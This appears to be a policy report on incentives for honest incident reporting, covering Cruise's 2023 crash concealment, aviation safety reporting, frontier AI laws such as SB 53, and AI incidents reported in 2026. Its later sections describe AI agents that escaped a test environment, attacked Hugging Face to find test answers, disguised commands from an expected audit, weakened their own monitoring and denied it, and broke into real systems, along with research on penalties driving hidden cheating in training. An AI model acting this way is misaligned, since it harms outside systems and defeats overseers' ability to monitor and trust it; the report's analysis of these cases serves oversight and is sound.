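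A company can also admit to a smaller failure than the one that occurred. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several harmful acts and find that the authority should keep examining some of the people who report less serious acts. Suppose an honest report costs $100,000 for a serious failure and $40,000 for a minor one, and the authority can take at most $1 million from anyone. It then needs to examine 10% of companies that report nothing and 6.25% of those that report a minor failure. A company that reports a serious failure as minor pays $40,000 and has a 6.25% chance of paying another $960,000. Its expected cost is $100,000, the same as for an honest report, so it gains nothing by lying.

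Kaplow and Shavell suggested that actual discounts for confessing were often too small, even where punishment was far from certain. They also pointed out that some people don't know they have broken a rule or misjudge their chance of being caught.

In their model, a report is valuable mainly because it saves the cost of an investigation. Reporting a safety failure can also help other companies avoid it, which may justify a larger discount even if deterrence weakens slightly. But no discount will get a company to report a fault it never looked for.

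### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

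Cruise briefed officials the next day. Cruise (2024) later published an inquiry it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees, including some of the presenters, had learned of the dragging before those meetings. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions, so they didn't mention it aloud to NHTSA or the California DMV. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The city's police, fire and transport departments did see it, and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

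The California DMV (2023) gave a different account in its suspension order. It wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and a forensic review couldn't determine which video Cruise had shown the department.

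The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, also objected to the delay. It found that Cruise had gone 15 days without giving it a full account, then claimed in a blog post that it had shared the information proactively. Cruise's employees say the commission had declined an offer to see the full video. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. The commission asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to that amount.

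The federal penalties were larger. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Federal prosecutors added a criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

| Authority | Reason for the sanction | Sanction |
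|---|---|---|
| California DMV | The car's behaviour and Cruise's omission | Suspension of the deployment and driverless testing permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | 15 days without a full account | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra oversight |
| Federal prosecutors | A false record in a federal investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

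The three fines come to about $2.1 million. The permits were worth far more, and it isn't clear that Cruise lost them because of what it left out. The California DMV gave the car's behaviour as a separate ground for immediate suspension, and its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance and misrepresentation as separate reasons for suspending the deployment permit.

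If the department would have suspended the permits anyway, Cruise was in the same position as the company with the $100 million permit, and the fines were the only extra cost of concealment. With a 90% chance of discovery, fines of $2.1 million make honesty more profitable than concealment only if the permits are worth less than about $19 million, and General Motors had put billions of dollars into Cruise.

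Nobody can know what the DMV would have done if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. Pony.ai is a rough comparison. It lost its permit soon after reporting a crash, and the California State Assembly's paper mentions no concealment. An honest account might not have prevented Cruise's suspension, but it might have shortened it, since Pony.ai was testing again, with a safety driver, by late 2022. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver but never regained its other two permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxi service.

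In 2023, the DMV had few ways to treat a company more leniently for being honest about its failures. After Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked roads and one collided with a fire engine that August, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 rules let the DMV order such limits, so it could restrict a company that reports a failure promptly and suspend one that hides it, although the rules don't commit it to doing so.

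Even on purely financial grounds, Cruise had little to gain by concealing the dragging, because it was almost certain to come out. Police and firefighters had been at the scene, and Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours of meeting with the agency.

The inquiry blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. Cruise later counted 165 pieces of press coverage, more than for any earlier incident. Bad publicity comes overnight, months before any fine, so the people who write the first report may care more about it than the company's owners would want.

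Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise's written report the day after the crash had to cover what happened after the impact, but it left out the dragging. Cruise didn't correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash.

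These findings are hard to reconcile. Companies sometimes admit to charges to avoid a trial, but Cruise also had an interest in the inquiry reaching a favourable conclusion. The written reports are the best evidence against Cruise, since a bad internet connection can't explain what they left out.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the inquiry and cooperating with them, but Cruise did both only after it knew that the government was investigating. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, a confession should earn a large reduction in penalty when the authorities have little evidence and a small one when they already have a strong case. Leniency late in an investigation may help prosecutors, but it gives companies little reason to report a failure that nobody else has noticed.

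### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

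The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the person and send back the part of the form with their name on it, stamped with the date. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

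The FAA may still learn about the mistake from another source, such as radar data. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

A report to the ASRS doesn't make the FAA more likely to discover a pilot's mistake, and it reduces the penalty if the FAA does, so filing is worthwhile at almost any detection rate. This protection looks too generous by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, because the penalty after a report is zero. But the protection excludes deliberate violations, so a pilot can't plan to break a rule and file a report afterwards. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid accidental mistakes, because those mistakes can endanger them too. A company's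 managers usually don't face the danger, so a similar waiver for companies could weaken deterrence more than it does for pilots.

NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. It uses them to warn the FAA and manufacturers about hazards such as confusing charts or faulty equipment. The volume shows that people trust the system, but the reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is. Filing is voluntary, NASA doesn't verify most accounts, and pilots may report a problem more often because they have recently heard about it.

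Denmark provides a better test of whether legal protection increases reporting. After a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, they filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Some of the increase probably came from the publicity and training that accompanied the law, but they are unlikely to explain a change of that size.

The ASRS protects individuals. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines, which waives fines if they disclose a violation before the agency finds it, stop it at once and fix the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million. The case shows that a programme meant for honest companies can also protect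 those that continue their violations if the regulator doesn't enforce the conditions.

It would also be hard to conceal a company's identity. A report about misreading a particular chart could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but so few companies run robotaxis or train frontier AI models that a useful technical description could easily reveal which one had filed the report.

### Penalties and concealment in AI training

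Developers face a related problem when they train AI models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. A model may learn to cheat, for example by passing a software test without solving the underlying problem. The developer can penalise the cheating that its monitoring system detects. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) asks when such a penalty stops the cheating and when it only makes the cheating harder to see.

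Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model in which an AI system can work on a task, cheat openly, cheat in a way that is harder to detect, or report that the task is impossible. A penalty can make the system return to real work on tasks it is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the system can switch from open to hidden cheating if avoiding the penalty outweighs the drawbacks of hiding. As with companies, a larger penalty makes concealment more valuable to a system that will cheat anyway.

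Two other responses don't always favour concealment. A developer can remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing a faulty test, or it can reward the system for reporting that a task is impossible. If it rewards such reports, it has to check some of them, because the system might otherwise give up on tasks it could solve. In Hochberg's simulations, rewarding such reports worked much more reliably when developers introduced the reward before the penalty.

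Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs of two language models. Of the 67 that passed two checks based on an automated deception detector, about half still did substantially worse on hidden tests than on the visible test. Such severe failures were less common in runs with larger penalties, so the data don't show that penalties increased concealment. The study that produced the runs also applied penalties throughout training rather than in response to a detected failure. Hochberg says the theory's conditions haven't yet been tested in training real language models.

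If the theory is right, a developer could truthfully report that its monitors found fewer failures after a fix, even though the real number had stayed the same. Hochberg recommends that developers report incidents and near misses to an independent body, along with what they changed in response and whether a separate monitor confirmed the improvement.

### Warnings that help competitors

For a frontier developer, the largest loss from an honest report may come from how competitors respond. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model while helping defenders fix the flaws. Rivals also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

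In one of Ding's illustrations, a laboratory that publishes a warning gains 4 units from better defences and a subsidy. Preparing the warning costs between 0 and 12 units. If a rival reacts by speeding up its research, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units because it has a valuable lead, while a less advanced one loses 1.

The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose about 1.8 units by publishing a warning, and does so only if preparing it costs less than 2.2. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.6 and publishes if preparation costs less than 3.4. If preparation costs 3 units, only the less advanced laboratory publishes, although both have the same evidence of danger.

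The rival knows that advanced laboratories are less likely to publish evidence of danger. In this example, 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, but only 60% of those that publish it are. At 60%, the rival gains as much from speeding up as from keeping to its plan. It speeds up after some warnings and not others, because if it always did, too few advanced laboratories would publish to make speeding up worthwhile, and if it never did, more of them would publish and speeding up would become worthwhile again.

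The table compares several subsidies, using Ding's figures. The first two columns of percentages cover only laboratories that have dangerous evidence.

| Rule | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11% | −0.020 |
| Subsidy of 1.725 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 38% | −0.039 |
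| Subsidy of 3.25 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 61% | −0.024 |
| Subsidy of 6.25 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |
| Subsidy of 3.25 and a confidential channel | 31.3% | 32.6% | 8% | −0.159 |

Without a subsidy, a laboratory publishes a warning only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, so it won't publish if a rival's reaction would add more risk than the warning removes. Because it ignores the harm an accident would do to others, it publishes too rarely. A moderate subsidy corrects this. A larger one produces more warnings, but the rival also speeds up more often, and eventually the extra risk outweighs the benefit. Counting warnings alone would therefore overrate the largest subsidies.

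A fine for staying silent would affect the laboratory's decision in the same way as a subsidy for publishing. In this model, a public reporting duty with heavy fines could therefore also raise accident risk by provoking rivals, even if every report were true.

A confidential channel reduces the loss from reporting instead of increasing the reward. The laboratory sends its evidence to defenders without the rival seeing it. Ding assumes that this reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and so prevents fewer accidents. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the channel, and the rest publish. If the rival reacted to public warnings more often, all the advanced laboratories would switch to the channel, and the rival could then infer that any laboratory issuing a public warning was not ahead. This keeps the rival from reacting often. With the channel, accident risk falls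 by more than six times as much as it does with the same subsidy alone.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and the model assumes only one rival and a channel that never leaks. Some companies that would have to fix flaws in widely used software, such as Google and Microsoft, also train AI models. A confidential warning to defenders could therefore reveal to competitors the lead that the laboratory wanted to hide from them.

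## Frontier AI laws built on published frameworks and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and to report the most serious failures of their models confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties. None of these laws requires a developer to have its safety evidence accepted by an official before it releases a model.

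### What a developer must publish

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a plain-text copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

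A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

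The framework must address ten topics, such as the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card.

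Developers also use models internally before anyone outside the company can. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use.

New York requires the same framework and transparency report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules, so New York could expand its requirements without a new law.

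### Which incidents count

The three states use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

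Only the last definition can cover an event that has not yet harmed anyone. It also requires the most judgement, and the developer is the first to make that judgement.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the marked differences between the two states' laws. The starting point may matter as much as the length of the deadline. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

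| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
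| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, and each state will publish anonymised totals once a year. The state laws don't require developers to notify people or organisations harmed by their models, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

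Confidentiality makes honest reporting less risky for developers. An incident also isn't in itself a violation of SB 53, so a developer that reports one on time owes no fine unless the report reveals something else, such as a breach of its own framework. And because the state can't suspend a model the way the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, the developer has much less to lose by reporting honestly.

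But a developer doesn't have much to lose by staying silent either. Hiding one incident from all three states could lead to penalties of at most $3 million for a first offence, which is 0.6% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. At the 10% detection rate in the earlier example, the expected penalty is at most $300,000, and an honest report could easily cost more. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties don't apply to them.

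Whistleblowers could make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Illinois offers similar protection. New York dropped these protections from the final version of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

### The developer writes the standard

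The state AI laws are close to self-certification, with incident reporting added. Unlike a carmaker, which certifies its vehicles against government standards, an AI developer writes most of the standard itself and then reports on whether it has met it. The states can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework or makes misleading statements about it, but the laws don't limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which tests it must pass.

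Holding developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework promises four weeks of testing by outside experts before every release, while another's says only that it will seek outside input where appropriate. If both then give outside experts two weeks, only the first has broken its framework and may be fined.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*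 (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to verification.

The auditor checks compliance but doesn't have to test the model or decide whether the framework is strict enough. In the example, an auditor would criticise the first developer and could approve the second. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises without taking notes. It chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The state and the public both receive a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials may not see the parts they need to judge the auditor's work.

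These audits could still improve the evidence. An auditor with access to unredacted documents can confirm that a test took place, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits, starting only in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. New York also removed an audit requirement before its law was final.

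### The European code of practice

The AI Act covers more models because it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the European Commission's AI Office another way.

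Developers that sign the code also write their own frameworks and must send them to the AI Office, along with a report on the risks of each model they put on the market, so the regulator sees more than the public does. The code gives developers two days to file a first incident report for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A death can be reportable under the code however the model contributed to it, while in California a single death counts only if it results from a loss of control or from someone tampering with or gaining access to the weights.

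The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which none of the state laws allows regulators to do.

### What the first year of SB 53 has produced

Nobody outside government can say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The California Office of Emergency Services' first report on them is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the office's page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first totals are due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

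Even when the total comes out, a low number will be hard to interpret. Developers don't have to confirm that they had no incidents, and they may have decided that some of their failures didn't meet the definitions.

There is more evidence about the published documents, but most of it can't show what the law changed. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, ten days after SB 53 took effect. All but two had a model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, and 376 (75%) included some information specifically about safety. Often this was a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how the developer had tested it.

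Most of these models are probably too small for the law to cover, and a single snapshot can't show a trend. But the survey suggests that customers put little pressure on developers to document safety. A model's download count had almost no relationship to how much safety information its card contained, which varied greatly by developer.

### Changes to frameworks that developers don't mention

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence on frameworks. It examines whether developers' own explanations tell readers what has changed. Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve of their revisions.

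A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. Zhu classed a material change as silent unless somebody who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Eight of the revisions came with an explanation that fell short of a full marked-up text. They contained 392 material changes.

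| Type of change | Number | Silent | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| All | 392 | 252 | 64% |

This definition of disclosure is demanding. In 134 of the 252 cases counted as silent, the developer mentioned the general area of the change but not its direction or content. The other 118 changes, or 30% of all changes, were not mentioned at all.

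Some of these changes made a commitment harder to test. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by whether a model could substantially speed up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped both the example and the dates, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

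Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions weakened, removed or moved them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The study doesn't weight changes by importance, so neither figure measures how much weaker or stronger the frameworks became overall.

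SB 53's requirement to justify changes doesn't seem to have made them easier to follow. The silent share was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five afterwards. But the mix of companies differed between the periods. Of the two companies that revised their frameworks in both, Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had an effect.

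A justification also doesn't have to list what changed. A developer can truthfully say that it made its procedures more flexible, which satisfies a duty to give reasons but leaves readers to compare the documents line by line. Anthropic has published marked-up text showing the changes for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

xAI gave no explanation for any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. SB 53 was in force by then, and a large developer would have owed the public a justification. Zhu doesn't assess whether xAI broke the law, but this looks like an easy case for the attorney general to examine, since it requires no access to the company's models.

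One important weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models helped with the coding, and other Claude models checked the results. The checking models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change had been fully or only partly announced. On a sample, though, their estimates of the silent share were only three to six percentage points lower than Zhu's, so the main finding doesn't depend heavily on who made that judgment.

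### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The models worked as about 1,200 separate agents. They escaped from the test environment, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they searched for the answers to the test. Hochberg recounts that OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

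Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake.

The definition about deception comes closest. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would audit their transcripts, and they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its own monitors used. It could therefore argue that the agents had not subverted its monitoring. A regulator could reply that they had tried to, and had just shown that they could escape and attack another company.

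A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical incidents, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for monitoring. Ford's late discovery of the BlueCruise crashes exposed the same weakness in the federal crash-reporting order.

The European code requires companies to report a serious cyberattack within five days, even if it injures nobody. It is less clear whether that duty covers an internal research model that nobody has put on the European market.

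An OpenAI agent had already breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government was not told until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The harm again fell far below the threshold in the state laws. Even if it had exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would have had to inform an emergency office in California. That office may forward reports to other American authorities, but the law has no provision for forwarding them to foreign governments.

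OpenAI has since published many more cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, so the company was still adding to the record months later. The state laws don't appear to have required OpenAI to publish them, since even a reportable incident goes to the state in confidence. The public therefore can't tell how many cases OpenAI left out.

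A further case fits the law's definition of deception better, because it happened outside a test and involved both a false statement and the developer's own controls. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. Whether the episode was reportable depends on whether the agent used deception to weaken the monitoring or only lied about it afterwards, and on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have filed a report, but reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check how it applied the definition.

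Anthropic disclosed four intrusions between 30 July and 9 September, starting within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and ignored signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Because these cases involved neither deception nor injury, they also fall outside the state definitions. British government testers, not Anthropic, reported a separate incident involving a Claude model.

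| Incident | Who brought it to light | Did a state AI law compel a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, before OpenAI had recognised its own agents | No |
| Medicare portal | Apparently OpenAI; the government learned about three months later | No |
| OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring | OpenAI | Possibly, under the deception definition |
| Four intrusions by Claude models | Anthropic | No |

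The sequence partly resembles the unraveling argument. Once the public knew that one developer's models had attacked an outside company, it was natural to ask whether other developers' models had too, and silence became more suspicious. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. But these disclosures began with a victim that detected an intruder and said so publicly, and a model that causes less visible harm may never prompt any.

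### Do the laws change what developers do?

The laws themselves support the argument that they mostly formalise existing practice. Legislators in both California and New York acknowledged in their findings that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, before any state required them, and developers' existing system cards can satisfy the transparency requirement. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and described the law as a foundation with limited reach.

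Supporters can reply that making a voluntary promise legally binding matters. A developer that quietly abandoned its framework in 2025 risked only criticism, but one that does so now risks a lawsuit by the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws also matter most for developers that wouldn't otherwise publish anything, and a study of the companies that already had frameworks provides little evidence about those developers.

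SB 53 seems to have shaped the form of at least one new document, Anthropic's separate compliance framework, first issued in December 2025. Its promise to justify material changes within 30 days repeats the statute almost word for word. The framework also has a detailed changelog, which the statute doesn't require. But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

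The confidential summaries of risks from internal use may prove more valuable than anything the laws have added to the public record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an internal research model, and OpenAI didn't owe a transparency report for it because it had not released the model. A state official who had read a candid assessment of that model's risks could have asked how OpenAI would notice if its agents escaped. The public can't tell whether such an assessment existed or what it covered.

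So far, the argument that the laws mostly formalise existing practice is stronger for published documents and public knowledge of incidents. Victims, outside testers and companies that chose to speak provided the important facts about the failures of 2026. It is still unclear whether the laws also mostly formalise existing practice in confidential reporting, and California's first totals will only partly answer that.

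California weakened SB 53 under pressure from the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company may have had a commercial reason as well as a safety one, because it had already received bad publicity for its own incidents and a broader reporting duty would make its competitors report theirs.

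## Government review of AI models before release

The United States has no licensing law for AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for federal agencies to examine AI models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had released that week.

### The order of 2 June

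The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it. In the same period, the agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

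The government can have the model for up to 30 days before those partners get it, and the public may get it later still. If the partners have it for a month before the public does, government access could begin 60 days before public release, rather than the 30 days that news reports often describe.

The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part, and it explicitly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The tests are also too narrow to cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

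Some accounts date the order to 21 May, probably because Trump had planned an earlier signing ceremony. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he postponed the ceremony hours before it was due to start.

The agencies finished the framework on time, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what it contained or who had seen it. Officials briefed selected companies on 4 August. Only companies that take part will receive the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the framework covers only closed models and leaves out those whose weights anyone can download. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the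 arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefings could have to decide whether to take part without seeing the rules. Critics warn that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

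The public may also see less of the government's own testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, and in May it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports of its reviews while agencies implemented the order.

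### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

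On Friday evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order included foreigners living in the United States (Kahn, 2026) and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described the evidence only verbally, and it concerned a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). Anthropic argued that stopping every model with a flaw this minor would halt new releases across the industry.

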